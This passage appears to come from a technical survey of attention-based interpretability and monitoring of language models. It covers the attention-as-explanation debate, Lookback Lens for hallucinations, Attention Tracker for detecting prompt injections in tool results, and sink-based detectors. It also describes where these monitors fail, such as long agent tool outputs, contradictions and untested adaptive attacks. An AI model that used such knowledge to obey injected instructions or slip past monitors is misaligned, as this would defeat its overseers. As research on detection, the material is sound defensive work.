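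Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, and compared this with removing them in an order based on gradients. An order that needs fewer removals is a better guide to what the decision depended on. In each of the 16 models that mixed context into the word or sentence vectors, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's comparison, which used a different test.

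These results are evidence against treating attention weights as a precise ranking of importance. Serrano and Smith call attention a noisy predictor of importance, which is milder than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper, "Attention is not Explanation."

### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the gradient comparison convincing but objected to how Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights. The component that computes these weights is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace overrode its output separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained model would produce the alternative weights.

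The deeper objection is that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that a set of attention weights can be informative even if another set would have produced the same prediction. An average IMDb review has 179 words and the model outputs one number, so many sets of weights can lead to the same result. Similarly, a person's reason for a decision can be true even if a second reason would have been enough. Jain and Wallace acknowledge in the published version of their paper that their alternative weights may be unlikely in practice and that several explanations may be valid.

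Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests of their own. In the first, they trained models with equal attention weights on all words. On two news datasets, this lowered F1 (a score that is high only when a classifier finds most positive cases with few false positives) by less than 0.01. They dropped these datasets because a model that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains its decisions.

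Next they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. Attention was stable on short film-review sentences (SST) but varied widely between runs for patients without diabetes. Large differences from the original weights are less striking where ordinary retraining also produces them.

For the third test, they built an adversary, a complete model trained to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This succeeded on several datasets. On IMDb, one adversary reached an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, and its attention weights diverged from the original's by an average of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. A properly trained model can therefore produce alternative weights, although they were harder to find than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search suggested.

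The last test gave attention weights to a simple classifier that processes each word without context. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this classifier too. The table shows F1 scores.

| Model and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
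| Simple, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple, from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four datasets, and helped most on diabetes. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on both film-review datasets, but they matched the original weights on anemia, where the adversary was closer to the original model.

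This is good evidence that learned attention picks out informative words, but weaker evidence of faithfulness. The adversary may have moved information about "waste" into the vector for "was". A high weight on "was" would then correctly describe where its classifier gets that information. The simple classifier receives only the word "was", so it can't use that information. Its failure shows that the weights don't suit the original words, but not whether they describe the adversary's computation. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advise caution to anyone who wants the one true explanation from attention.

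### From one attention layer to a Transformer

The 2019 percentages don't transfer to language models. In the recurrent classifiers, all information from the text had to pass through one row of weights. A token in LLaMA 7B has 1,024 such rows, and the residual connection carries the token's own content around all of them. Changing one head may not affect the prediction because other heads supply the same information. Jain and Wallace could also change the weights while keeping the vectors fixed, but changing a head in an early layer of a language model alters the hidden states in every later layer.

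The problem of mixed context does carry over to Transformers and is worse there, which is why methods such as rollout trace attention back through all the layers.

Another weakness is that attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether an input supported or opposed the prediction. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model's confidence fell. If it rose, the input had counted against the prediction. Their tests included two Transformers that answer questions about images, VisualBERT and LXMERT. Raw attention was among the worst of nine explanation methods. Multiplying the weights by the length of the value vectors did not solve the problem, because lengths are never negative either, but multiplying attention by its gradient helped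 considerably. A monitor therefore can't tell from high attention alone whether the model is following an instruction or rejecting it.

### A formal defence and its gap

The strongest theoretical objection to treating attention weights as an explanation is that they are often not identifiable, meaning that different sets of weights could have produced the same output. Brunner and colleagues showed this in 2020. For example, suppose three tokens have values of 1, 0 and −1, single numbers for simplicity. The weights (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) and (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) both give an output of 0, although the middle token gets the least weight in the first set and the most in the second.

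If the number of attended tokens exceeds the length of a value vector by more than one, some other set of attention weights always gives the same head output. A head in LLaMA 7B has value vectors of length 128, so its weights are not unique once a token attends to 130 or more tokens.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, try to restore uniqueness. They split each row of weights into two parts:

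a = a(efficient) + a(null)

The null part sums to zero and adds nothing to the head's output. Removing it leaves what Naim and Asher call efficient attention. In the example, both rows become (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). For the same value vectors, two rows have the same efficient attention if and only if they produce the same output. Naim and Asher conclude that efficient attention can support a causal explanation of the form "had the attention been different, the prediction would have been different".

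They also claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative and so form a probability distribution, but the proof is wrong. With the same three values, the row (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) becomes about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15), which sums to 1 and gives the same output of 0.97 but has a negative weight.

Even without this error, uniqueness would not make the weights a measure of importance. The middle token contributes nothing because its value is 0, yet it gets an efficient weight of 0.33 in both rows of the first example. Efficient attention is best understood as another way of writing the head's output. It shows that the output of the attention step matters, which few critics would deny, but not which tokens mattered.

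The experiments add little evidence about language models because Naim and Asher used the 2019 type of classifier. Replacing attention with efficient attention left predictions almost unchanged, as expected from the algebra. To show that different efficient weights change predictions, they replaced each weight a with 1 − a. For a text of n words, these new weights sum to n − 1 instead of 1. Without rescaling, the classifier therefore receives a far larger vector than usual, which could by itself explain the changed predictions.

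### Changing attention in language models

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax, in every head and layer of decoder-only Transformers. The largest bonus, 2, multiplies a token's exponentiated score by 7.4. After renormalisation, average attention to these tokens at a distance of five positions rose by 16% to 24%.

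The change had no effect on the use of context in GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2. It showed signs of harm in the 3-billion version, and its gains and losses roughly cancelled out in OPT-1.3B. In a separate experiment, inserting commas between clauses improved predictions 40 to 80 tokens away. Dangal and Shakya infer that such tokens contribute through what their hidden states contain rather than how much attention they receive.

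This is evidence that average attention doesn't control performance. It doesn't rule out a causal role for particular heads, because a uniform bonus may help some heads and disrupt others. The LLaMA results come from only two random seeds per model, and the researchers didn't check that attention had shifted at the longer distances where they measured behaviour.

A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of text inserted into a model's context. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only effective kind received less. The attention figures cover 36 matched cases and are averaged across all heads in one layer.

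### Learning which heads predict the effect of removing text

Averages like these give every head equal weight, though some heads are more informative than others. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' football question about the shortest field goal, one head in layer 19 attended to the three field-goal distances in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns how much weight to give each head. Under its standard of faithfulness, a source matters if hiding it makes the response less likely.

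AT2 predicts the effect of hiding several sources at once by adding up the scores of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on new examples by removing the five highest-scoring sources and measuring the fall in the response's log-probability. They also checked whether the predicted effects of random removals ranked in the same order as the actual effects. AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients. It also worked on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, where the task was to find the earlier thoughts that influenced the final answer.

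Each question in the HotpotQA dataset requires two passages from a larger collection. In a test on these questions, keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the answers more than selecting passages by average attention did. *AttnTrace* (2025), a method for finding the planted text behind a manipulated answer, still starts from the average attention over heads, layers and response tokens.

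AT2 largely refutes the claim that attention has no reliable relation to a model's output. Attention weights do contain information about the output, but someone has to learn which heads carry it. AT2 also runs more than eight times as fast as the single backward pass that a gradient method needs. That speed is a reason to use attention even though gradient methods already measure importance, a choice that Bastings and Filippova questioned in 2020, according to *Order in the Court* (2021).

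However, its additive scores cannot capture redundancy between sentences. If two sentences both contain the answer, hiding either one alone may change nothing, while hiding both changes the response completely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish influence from support. A passage can lead the model to make a statement that the passage does not justify, so a high score alone doesn't rule out a hallucination.

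### Explaining one decision and predicting a failure

A monitor doesn't need to explain individual decisions, as long as its scores tend to be higher in bad cases than in good ones. If five sentences in a document each support an answer, the attention weight on any one of them may not explain the answer, because the model would give the same answer without that sentence. Total attention to the document could still be lower, on average, when the model makes something up, and that would be enough for a detector. Even if shuffling the weights afterwards left every answer unchanged, the monitor's ROC-AUC would stay the same, because the monitor uses the weights the model originally computed.

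Some signals fail even this easier test. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that forbid the model from using a certain word. Among the hardest prompts, average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when the model complied. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. A monitor based on these averages would do little better than guessing, although individual heads might contain a signal that averaging hides.

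The 2019 experiments also give evidence that retraining can change attention while leaving behaviour much the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary was trained to do this, and on the diabetes task a new random initialization was enough to change the attention weights substantially. The operator of an attention monitor therefore has to retest it after every round of training.

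## How Lookback Lens and Attention Tracker measure attention to the prompt

Lookback Lens and Attention Tracker reduce each head's row of attention weights to the share that goes to a whole stretch of text, instead of ranking individual words. Lookback Lens measures attention to the source a model has to summarise or answer from, and flags statements that the source does not support. Attention Tracker measures attention to the original instruction and raises an alarm when that attention is low, which may mean that a document contains a competing instruction.

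### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, studied contextual hallucinations, in which the prompt contains the correct facts and the model still gets them wrong. They suspected that these errors depend on how the model divides its attention between the source and its own earlier output. At each step they calculate, for every head, the average weight on a context token, A(context), and the average weight on a token the model has already generated, A(new). The lookback ratio is

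A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

Suppose the context has 100 tokens, the model has written 20, and one head puts 0.6 of its attention on the context and 0.4 on the new text. The average attention per token is 0.6 / 100 = 0.006 for the context and 0.4 / 20 = 0.02 for the new text, so the ratio is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.02), or about 0.23. The ratio is low even though most of the attention goes to the context, because each new token gets, on average, over three times as much as each context token. An even spread over all 120 tokens would give 0.5. Using averages keeps a long document from producing a high ratio just because it is long.

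Binkowski and colleagues print the formula with A(new) in the numerator, which would give 0.77 in this example. A logistic regression trained on that version would make the same predictions with the signs of its weights reversed, but anyone interpreting a single head needs to know which version they have.

### The classifier over all heads

Lookback Lens averages each head's ratio over a span of generated tokens. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat this gives 1,024 numbers per span, and a logistic regression turns them into a probability that the span is factual.

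To get training examples, Chuang and colleagues had the model summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions. Each question came with three documents, only one of which contained the answer. GPT-4o then marked the unsupported spans. It found 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct. Human reviewers checked a sample of each and agreed with 97% of its judgments on summaries and 94% on answers.

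The easier test uses spans with known boundaries. The harder one slides a window of eight tokens along the response, which is closer to real use, where the start of an error isn't known in advance. The table gives ROC-AUC, with ranges covering the two tasks, summarization and question answering. "New task" means training on one and testing on the other.

| Monitor | Known spans, same task | Known spans, new task | Windows, same task | Windows, new task |
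|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.89–0.91 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.85–0.87 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.83–0.91 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.58–0.59 |
| Text classifier | – | 0.59–0.77 | – | 0.57–0.62 |

The text classifier is a small model that other researchers trained on about 731,000 examples to check whether one text supports another. With windows, the hidden-state classifier is clearly better than Lookback Lens on the task it was trained for. Lookback Lens transfers clearly better to the other task, but its score of 0.66 is still weak.

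Lookback Lens beats the text classifier in every comparison. GPT-4o produced the labels by reading the text, so a good enough reader can find the errors there, and the result doesn't show that attention contains information the text lacks. The advantage of attention in this experiment is that monitoring it takes much less computation than running such a reader, since the model has already computed the weights.

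The classifier learns positive weights for some heads, where more attention to the context goes with accurate text, and negative weights for others, where more attention to the model's own output does. With known spans, a classifier trained on questions and tested on summaries reached 0.85 with all heads and 0.83 with the 100 heads whose weights were largest in either direction. Using only the 100 most positive heads gave 0.75, and using only the 100 most negative gave 0.74. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the negative heads keep a response self-consistent. Averaging all heads into one matrix would let the opposite effects of positive and negative heads cancel.

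LLaMA-2-13B-Chat has 1,600 heads, so it can't use the smaller model's classifier directly. Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear regression to reconstruct the 7B model's ratios from the 13B model's. When the spans were known and the task changed, the 7B classifier scored 0.74 on summaries and 0.78 on questions, compared with 0.84 on both for classifiers trained on the 13B model itself. With windows instead of known spans, every version scored between 0.59 and 0.64. These two models belong to the same family, and head positions don't correspond between families. For one hallucinated token examined in *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026), the ratios of matching heads in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had a correlation of only 0.04.

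### Choosing among candidate continuations

The same classifier can also guide what the model writes. The model generates eight alternative continuations of eight tokens each, the classifier scores them, and the software keeps the one with the highest score, then repeats.

Chuang and colleagues tried this with a classifier trained only on the 1,000 news summaries. It raised the share of correct summaries on XSum, a different news dataset, from 49.0% to 58.6%, and accuracy on question answering from 71.2% to 74.2%. The extra candidates alone don't explain the gain on XSum, because hidden-state classifiers chose from candidates generated in the same way and only 47.5% to 48.9% of the resulting summaries were correct. The text classifier did about as well as Lookback Lens, with 59.0% on XSum and 74.2% on question answering, but it was trained on roughly 700 times as many examples.

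The method's main drawback is that it generates eight continuations and discards seven. It also can't help when all eight contain an error. The experiment shows that the score can pick out better text, but Chuang and colleagues didn't change any attention weights, so they didn't test whether more attention to the source would make the model more accurate.

### The distraction effect

A prompt injection is text in an email, web page or other data that gives the model an attacker's instruction. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) studied how injections affect attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. With ordinary data, much of this attention in certain heads went to the original instruction. When the data contained an injection, attention in those heads shifted to the injected instruction. Hung and colleagues call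 this shift the distraction effect and found that it was stronger for types of attack that succeeded more often.

To find the heads concerned, they paired a trivial instruction with 30 random sentences from GPT-4, then added a basic injected instruction to each sentence to make 30 attack examples. For every head they calculated the mean m and standard deviation s of the attention to the original instruction in both sets. They kept a head if

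m(normal) − 4 × s(normal) > m(attack) + 4 × s(attack)

Suppose a head's attention to the instruction averages 0.60 with normal data and 0.20 with injected data, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. Subtracting four standard deviations from the first mean gives 0.48, and adding four standard deviations to the second gives 0.36. The head qualifies because 0.48 is larger. If both standard deviations were 0.06, the results would be 0.36 and 0.44, and the head would not qualify despite the same difference in means.

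In Llama 3 8B, about three of the 1,024 heads qualify, or roughly 0.3%. Using only these heads gave a ROC-AUC of 0.986 on one benchmark, compared with 0.821 for an average over all heads. Replacing the 4 in the rule with a 3 kept 2.1% of all heads and gave 0.985, but with a 5 only about one head remained and the score fell to 0.869. The number of heads varies by model. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a plug-in that offers Attention Tracker as a ready-made monitor, lists 41 for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B.

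### The focus score

The focus score is the total attention from the last prompt token to the instruction, averaged over the selected heads:

focus score = (1 / number of selected heads) × sum over those heads of attention to the instruction

If three heads give the instruction attention scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the focus score is 0.6. A focus score below a chosen threshold triggers the alarm. The score is available before the model writes anything, so the software can block the request before there is any output.

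However, *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) points out that the public code calculates a different quantity. It divides each head's attention to the instruction by its total attention to the instruction and the data. If a head puts 0.12 of its attention on the instruction, 0.08 on the data and 0.80 on other tokens, such as formatting tokens or an attention sink, the printed formula gives 0.12, while the code gives 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60. A threshold set for one version therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

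Hung and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows ROC-AUC on their two benchmarks, given as a range where the result varies by model.

| Detector | Open-Prompt-Injection | deepset |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Prompt-Guard, a text classifier from Meta | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Protect AI's text classifier | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Asking the model whether the text is safe | 0.52–0.75 | 0.49–0.92 |
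| Checking whether the model can still repeat a given word | 0.27–0.99 | 0.45–0.70 |

Attention Tracker is the only method that does well on both. The deepset result is less realistic than it looks, because that dataset contains no separate instructions. Hung and colleagues put the same dummy instruction before every entry, so the score measures whether an injection draws attention away from an arbitrary phrase. With other dummy instructions, the smallest model's result ranged from 0.893 to 0.972.

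### What each method counts as the prompt

| | Lookback Lens | Attention Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Where attention comes from | Generated tokens, averaged over a span | Last token of the prompt |
| Text whose share it measures | The whole prompt | The original instruction |
| Heads | All, each with a learned weight | A selected few, weighted equally |
| Labelled examples | 1,000 summaries or 2,655 answers with marked errors | 30 ordinary and 30 injected sentences |
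| Earliest alarm | After the model has written part of the answer | Before the first word of the answer |

Hung and colleagues describe Attention Tracker as training-free. Kawasaki and Lee correctly object that selecting heads requires labelled examples, although a script can generate these in minutes without anyone judging real responses. The labels for Lookback Lens took far more work and depend on the errors of one particular model.

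The methods also treat the prompt differently. *AggTruth* (2025), which proposes another attention-based detector, notes that Lookback Lens counts the system prompt and the user's question as context, and suggests that this could make it less robust when the input changes. Grouping them with the documents also means that the ratio can't distinguish attention to an instruction from attention to a document. If the model obeys an instruction injected into a document, its attention to the injected text counts as attention to the context, so the response could look well grounded. Attention Tracker avoids this problem, but it requires the exact boundary between the instruction and the data.

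### Later tests of Attention Tracker

Later work confirms the results on short prompts. Kawasaki and Lee repeated the deepset test with the same five models and got an average ROC-AUC of 0.97. *BASIS* (2026) reports 1.000 for Attention Tracker on each of six models when the task is only to detect whether an injection is present.

The method did much worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out tasks with tools and the injections sit inside long, structured tool results. Its average was 0.57, close to guessing, and selecting the heads on AgentDojo examples raised it only to 0.62. Hung and colleagues had found that input length barely changed the focus score, but they hadn't tested tool results of this kind. One likely reason for the failure, found by Kawasaki and Lee, is that Attention Tracker's selection rule discards every head that gives the user's instruction a larger share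 of attention when an injection is present. In the smallest model, 41.7% of heads did this.

Their alternative, AttnDA, keeps every head and gives it a positive or negative weight according to how well it separates the two classes. It reached 0.94 on new AgentDojo examples when trained on that benchmark, but only 0.62 when trained on Hung and colleagues' synthetic sentences.

Kawasaki and Lee's 0.94 should be treated with caution because it comes from just 51 AgentDojo samples. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) also shows that a classifier can score well on this benchmark using cues other than the injection itself. Given only seven numbers about position in the conversation and text length, and nothing from the model, a classifier reached 0.96 to 0.98 on applications it had seen in training. AttnDA may have picked up similar cues, since length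 affects how attention divides between instruction and data.

Kawasaki and Lee also trained each method on one benchmark and tested it on the others. Attention Tracker averaged 0.75, AttnDA 0.79, and a classifier on the last layer's hidden state 0.58. Chuang and colleagues also found that attention shares did better than hidden states in their window test, which used different models and a different kind of failure. This makes it more credible that attention shares transfer better than raw hidden states, although both studies used simple hidden-state classifiers. A likely explanation is that a hidden state contains far more detail about the particular words, which a classifier can mistake for the signal.

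In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested Attention Tracker on two newer models and separated the injections that the model followed from those it ignored. They gave each model 2,000 injections and used 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format as the comparison group.

| Model | All injections | Followed | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 |
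| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

The focus score is therefore much better at detecting injections the model will follow than at detecting injections in general. This fits how the score works, because a model can't follow an injected instruction without drawing on its text. PIShield, a hidden-state probe trained to detect the presence of an injection, showed the opposite pattern on Qwen, scoring 0.637 on followed injections and 0.898 on ignored ones. The focus score is more useful for stopping the model from obeying an attacker, while the probe is more useful for recording every attempt.

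The gap between followed and ignored injections may partly reflect their wording, because Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks (53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma) with strengthened versions that succeeded. The attacks also weren't designed to keep the focus score high, so these results don't show how well the monitor would detect attacks by someone who knows about it and tries to keep the score high.

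### Answers that attend to the source and misstate it

Attention weights show only which tokens a head draws on, so they can look normal when a model attends to the year 2022 in its source but writes 2023. Lookback Lens should have trouble detecting this kind of error, and the best available test suggests that it does.

In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of answers based on the output of tools such as search engines and databases. Some answers contradict the tool's output, some add unsupported content, and some offer an action that no available tool can perform. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 1, first for locating the exact erroneous words and then for classifying whole responses.

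| Monitor and test | Contradiction | Added content | Impossible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, exact words | 0.004 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o reading the text, exact words | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Lookback Lens, whole response | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o reading the text, whole response | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Lookback Lens found almost no contradictions, while its results on the other errors were moderate. Part of the reason is that the first test requires a close match with the marked words, and a contradiction may be a single number. But the gap remains in the second test, which doesn't require a close match. Reading the text works far better for finding contradictions than measuring attention to it. GPT-4o, which had no special training for this task, found many of them by comparing the answer with the tool's output.

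The size of the failure is less certain. Many of the answers came from other models, and Ivanov and colleagues created many contradictions by changing the tool's output after the answer was written. The recorded attention therefore often comes from a model processing an existing answer rather than making the mistake itself. Chuang and colleagues avoided such data because they consider attention more meaningful when the model has written the text. The paper is also inconsistent about how the classifier was trained. Its main results list news summaries as the training data, but in its appendix only classifiers trained on ToolHACE come close to those scores. None of the classifiers in the appendix scored above 0.051 on locating contradictions.

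*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) also found, in an experiment on context length, that restricting attention to the relevant text did not guarantee a right answer. It added up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens to a prompt and masked them so that the model could not attend to them. Llama 3's score on school mathematics problems still dropped by 19.6 from 86.1, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped by 21.1 from 62.8.

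The lookback ratio also can't reveal an error in the source. If a supplied article gives the wrong date and the model copies it, the statement is false but well grounded in the article, so a high ratio would be correct. Attention Tracker has a similar difficulty with legitimate requests that require attention to instructions inside the data, as when a user asks a model to follow the assembly steps in a manual. Gupta and Tembey cite AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark on which injection defences that did well in fixed tests blocked helpful instructions of this kind.

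## How SinkProbe detects hallucinations from attention sinks

Lookback Lens treats the whole prompt as context, including tokens that have nothing to do with the question. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that one such token, the marker that opens the text, took almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B. Binkowski and colleagues' SinkProbe uses the strength of such attention sinks to predict whether a model's answer is wrong.

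### Why models develop sinks

An attention head can attend to a sink when no earlier token is useful. This changes the hidden state very little, because the sink's value vector is usually very short. Barbero and colleagues describe one such head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and the apostrophe has the longest value vector in the text. Otherwise the head attends to the opening marker, which has the shortest value vector, so it adds almost nothing to the hidden state.

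Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained small models to find out when sinks appear. In a model with about 60 million parameters, sinks emerged between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps. The researchers count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average. By this measure, 99% of heads in Llama 3 8B had a sink on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens, so the content of the text hardly matters. When the researchers replaced softmax with a sigmoid function that doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, models with up to a billion parameters developed no sinks. This is good evidence that the sum-to-1 rule is at least part of the cause.

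Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks are useful because they limit how much tokens mix. Every attention step blends information from several tokens, and after dozens of layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to tell apart. Attention that goes to a sink adds almost nothing to the blend. If this is right, deeper models and longer texts should produce stronger sinks, and they do. The share of heads that put at least 0.8 of their attention on the first token is 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. In small models that Barbero and colleagues trained, sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and much more common when the texts were longer.

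They also changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, from "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to other tokens' hidden states. It spread much further when they removed the opening marker. However, the wider spread in Gemma could be one symptom of a general breakdown, because a model that always had this marker in training may work badly without it. In one of their own small models, removing the marker cut the share of heads with sinks from 91% to almost zero, but it also raised the validation loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56.

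### The sink score and the probe

A token's sink score in one head is the average attention it receives from itself and all later tokens:

s(i) = (A(i, i) + A(i+1, i) + … + A(T, i)) / (T − i + 1)

A(u, i) is the weight from token u to token i, and T is the number of tokens. Gu and colleagues use this denominator, but the SinkProbe paper prints T − i, which would divide by zero for the last token under the paper's own numbering.

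The table shows one head's attention weights for a four-token text. Each row lists the weights of one attending token, and the last line gives the column averages, leaving out the zeros above the diagonal.

| Attending token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Sink score** | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

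SinkProbe sorts the scores of each head and keeps the k highest. With k = 2, this head contributes 0.75 and 0.25. Sorting discards token positions, so a classifier can compare lists from texts of different lengths. SinkProbe then joins the lists from all heads and layers. Llama 3.2 3B has 672 heads, so k = 10 gives 6,720 numbers. A logistic regression turns these into a probability that the answer is a hallucination.

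The highest-ranked sink is almost always in the prompt and is usually the opening marker. From the third rank on, sinks are increasingly in the answer, especially on mathematics problems. Most are special markers, spaces and punctuation. The averaging may cause some of this shift, because a token near the end has few successors, so its score is an average of very few weights, including its attention to itself. In the example, the score of token 4 consists only of self-attention.

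A drawback of SinkProbe is that it can flag a hallucination only after the model has finished its answer. A token's column of attention weights grows with every new token, and Binkowski and colleagues calculate the scores from the complete answer.

### Three earlier detectors

*LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024), the simplest of the earlier methods, averages the logarithms of the weights that each token puts on itself. In the example, these weights are 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so the score is −1.38. The method needs no training. On passages with human annotations of false statements, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.72 using layer 21 of Llama 2 7B, but at a false positive rate of 5%, it detected only 15% of the passages with hallucinations. Results also varied widely from layer to layer, and on the same model's summaries of supplied articles, the ROC-AUC was just 0.54.

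LapEigvals comes from Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*. They treated each attention matrix A as a graph, with tokens as nodes and weights as connections, and suspected that hallucinations go with bottlenecks in the flow of information. Graph theory often studies bottlenecks through the eigenvalues of a matrix called the Laplacian:

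L = D − A

D has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal. Its diagonal entries are the average attention that each token receives, which are the sink scores.

An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which the determinant of L − λI is zero. Finding eigenvalues usually takes a lot of computation, but the causal mask makes it trivial. The mask sets every entry of A above the diagonal to zero, and D and I have no entries there either, so L − λI is also zero above the diagonal. Its first row then has a single nonzero entry. Expanding the determinant along that row gives this entry times the determinant of a smaller matrix of the same shape, and repeating the step leaves the product of the diagonal entries:

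(L(1, 1) − λ) × (L(2, 2) − λ) × … × (L(T, T) − λ) = 0

A product is zero only when one of its factors is zero, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries of L:

λ(i) = s(i) − A(i, i)

Each eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus its attention to itself. In the example, the eigenvalues are −0.25, −0.07, 0.05 and 0. LapEigvals keeps the largest eigenvalues from every head, compresses them and trains a logistic regression on the result.

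The eigenvalues depend only on column averages and self-attention, so two heads that connect tokens in quite different ways can have identical eigenvalues. The success of LapEigvals is therefore not evidence of bottlenecks, which weakens the method's original motivation. The formula also implies that the first token's eigenvalue can never be above zero, because that token can attend only to itself and its self-attention is always 1. As a result, LapEigvals may discard the strongest sink, which SinkProbe ranks first.

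TOHA measures how closely an answer is attached to its prompt. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) defines the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight and sets all distances within the prompt to zero. TOHA then finds the links with the smallest total distance that connect every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. If tokens 1 and 2 in the example are the prompt, the best links run from token 3 to token 1 (0.3) and from token 4 to token 1 (0.5), for a total of 0.8, or 0.4 per answer token. TOHA averages the per-token distance over at most ten heads, chosen because their distances differ most between hallucinated and well-grounded answers. About 50 labelled examples are enough to choose them.

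### How closely the detectors are related

Binkowski and colleagues present the sink score as the common basis of these methods and of Lookback Lens, but only the score's link with LapEigvals is algebraic.

| Detector | Result for the example | Link to the sink score |
|---|---|---|
| LapEigvals | 0.05, 0, −0.07, −0.25 | Exact: sink score minus self-attention |
| LLM-Check | −1.38 | Indirect: a strong sink leaves less weight for self-attention |
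| TOHA | 0.4 per answer token | Indirect: links to a sink can be short |
| Lookback Lens | One ratio per answer token | Indirect: attention to a sink is not available to other tokens |

A low LLM-Check score doesn't require a sink. Suppose token 4 puts 0.1 of its attention on itself and either puts the other 0.9 on token 1 or spreads it evenly over the first three tokens. The LLM-Check score is −1.38 in both cases, but token 1's sink score is 0.85 in the first and 0.70 in the second. In Lookback Lens, a sink raises attention to the context if it is in the prompt and lowers it if it is in the answer.

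TOHA is harder to explain, because a strong sink in the prompt shortens the distance, and a short distance is supposed to indicate a well-grounded answer. Yet in the heads that TOHA selects, Bazarova and colleagues often saw strong attention to the first token when the answer was a hallucination. Both can be true if grounded answers attend even more strongly to specific words in the prompt. Many of the selected heads are copying heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and default to the first token if there is none. In these heads, a strong sink could mean that the prompt contained nothing to copy.

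### Results on seven datasets

Binkowski and colleagues tested SinkProbe on Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-3.5 (4B), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo (12B). They used a program to check the answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPT-4.1 to compare the other answers with reference answers. They evaluated each probe with five-fold cross-validation, using the same folds for every method. The table gives the range of ROC-AUC across the four models. The TOHA column shows results for a variant of the original method that uses the distances from all heads as input to a logistic regression.

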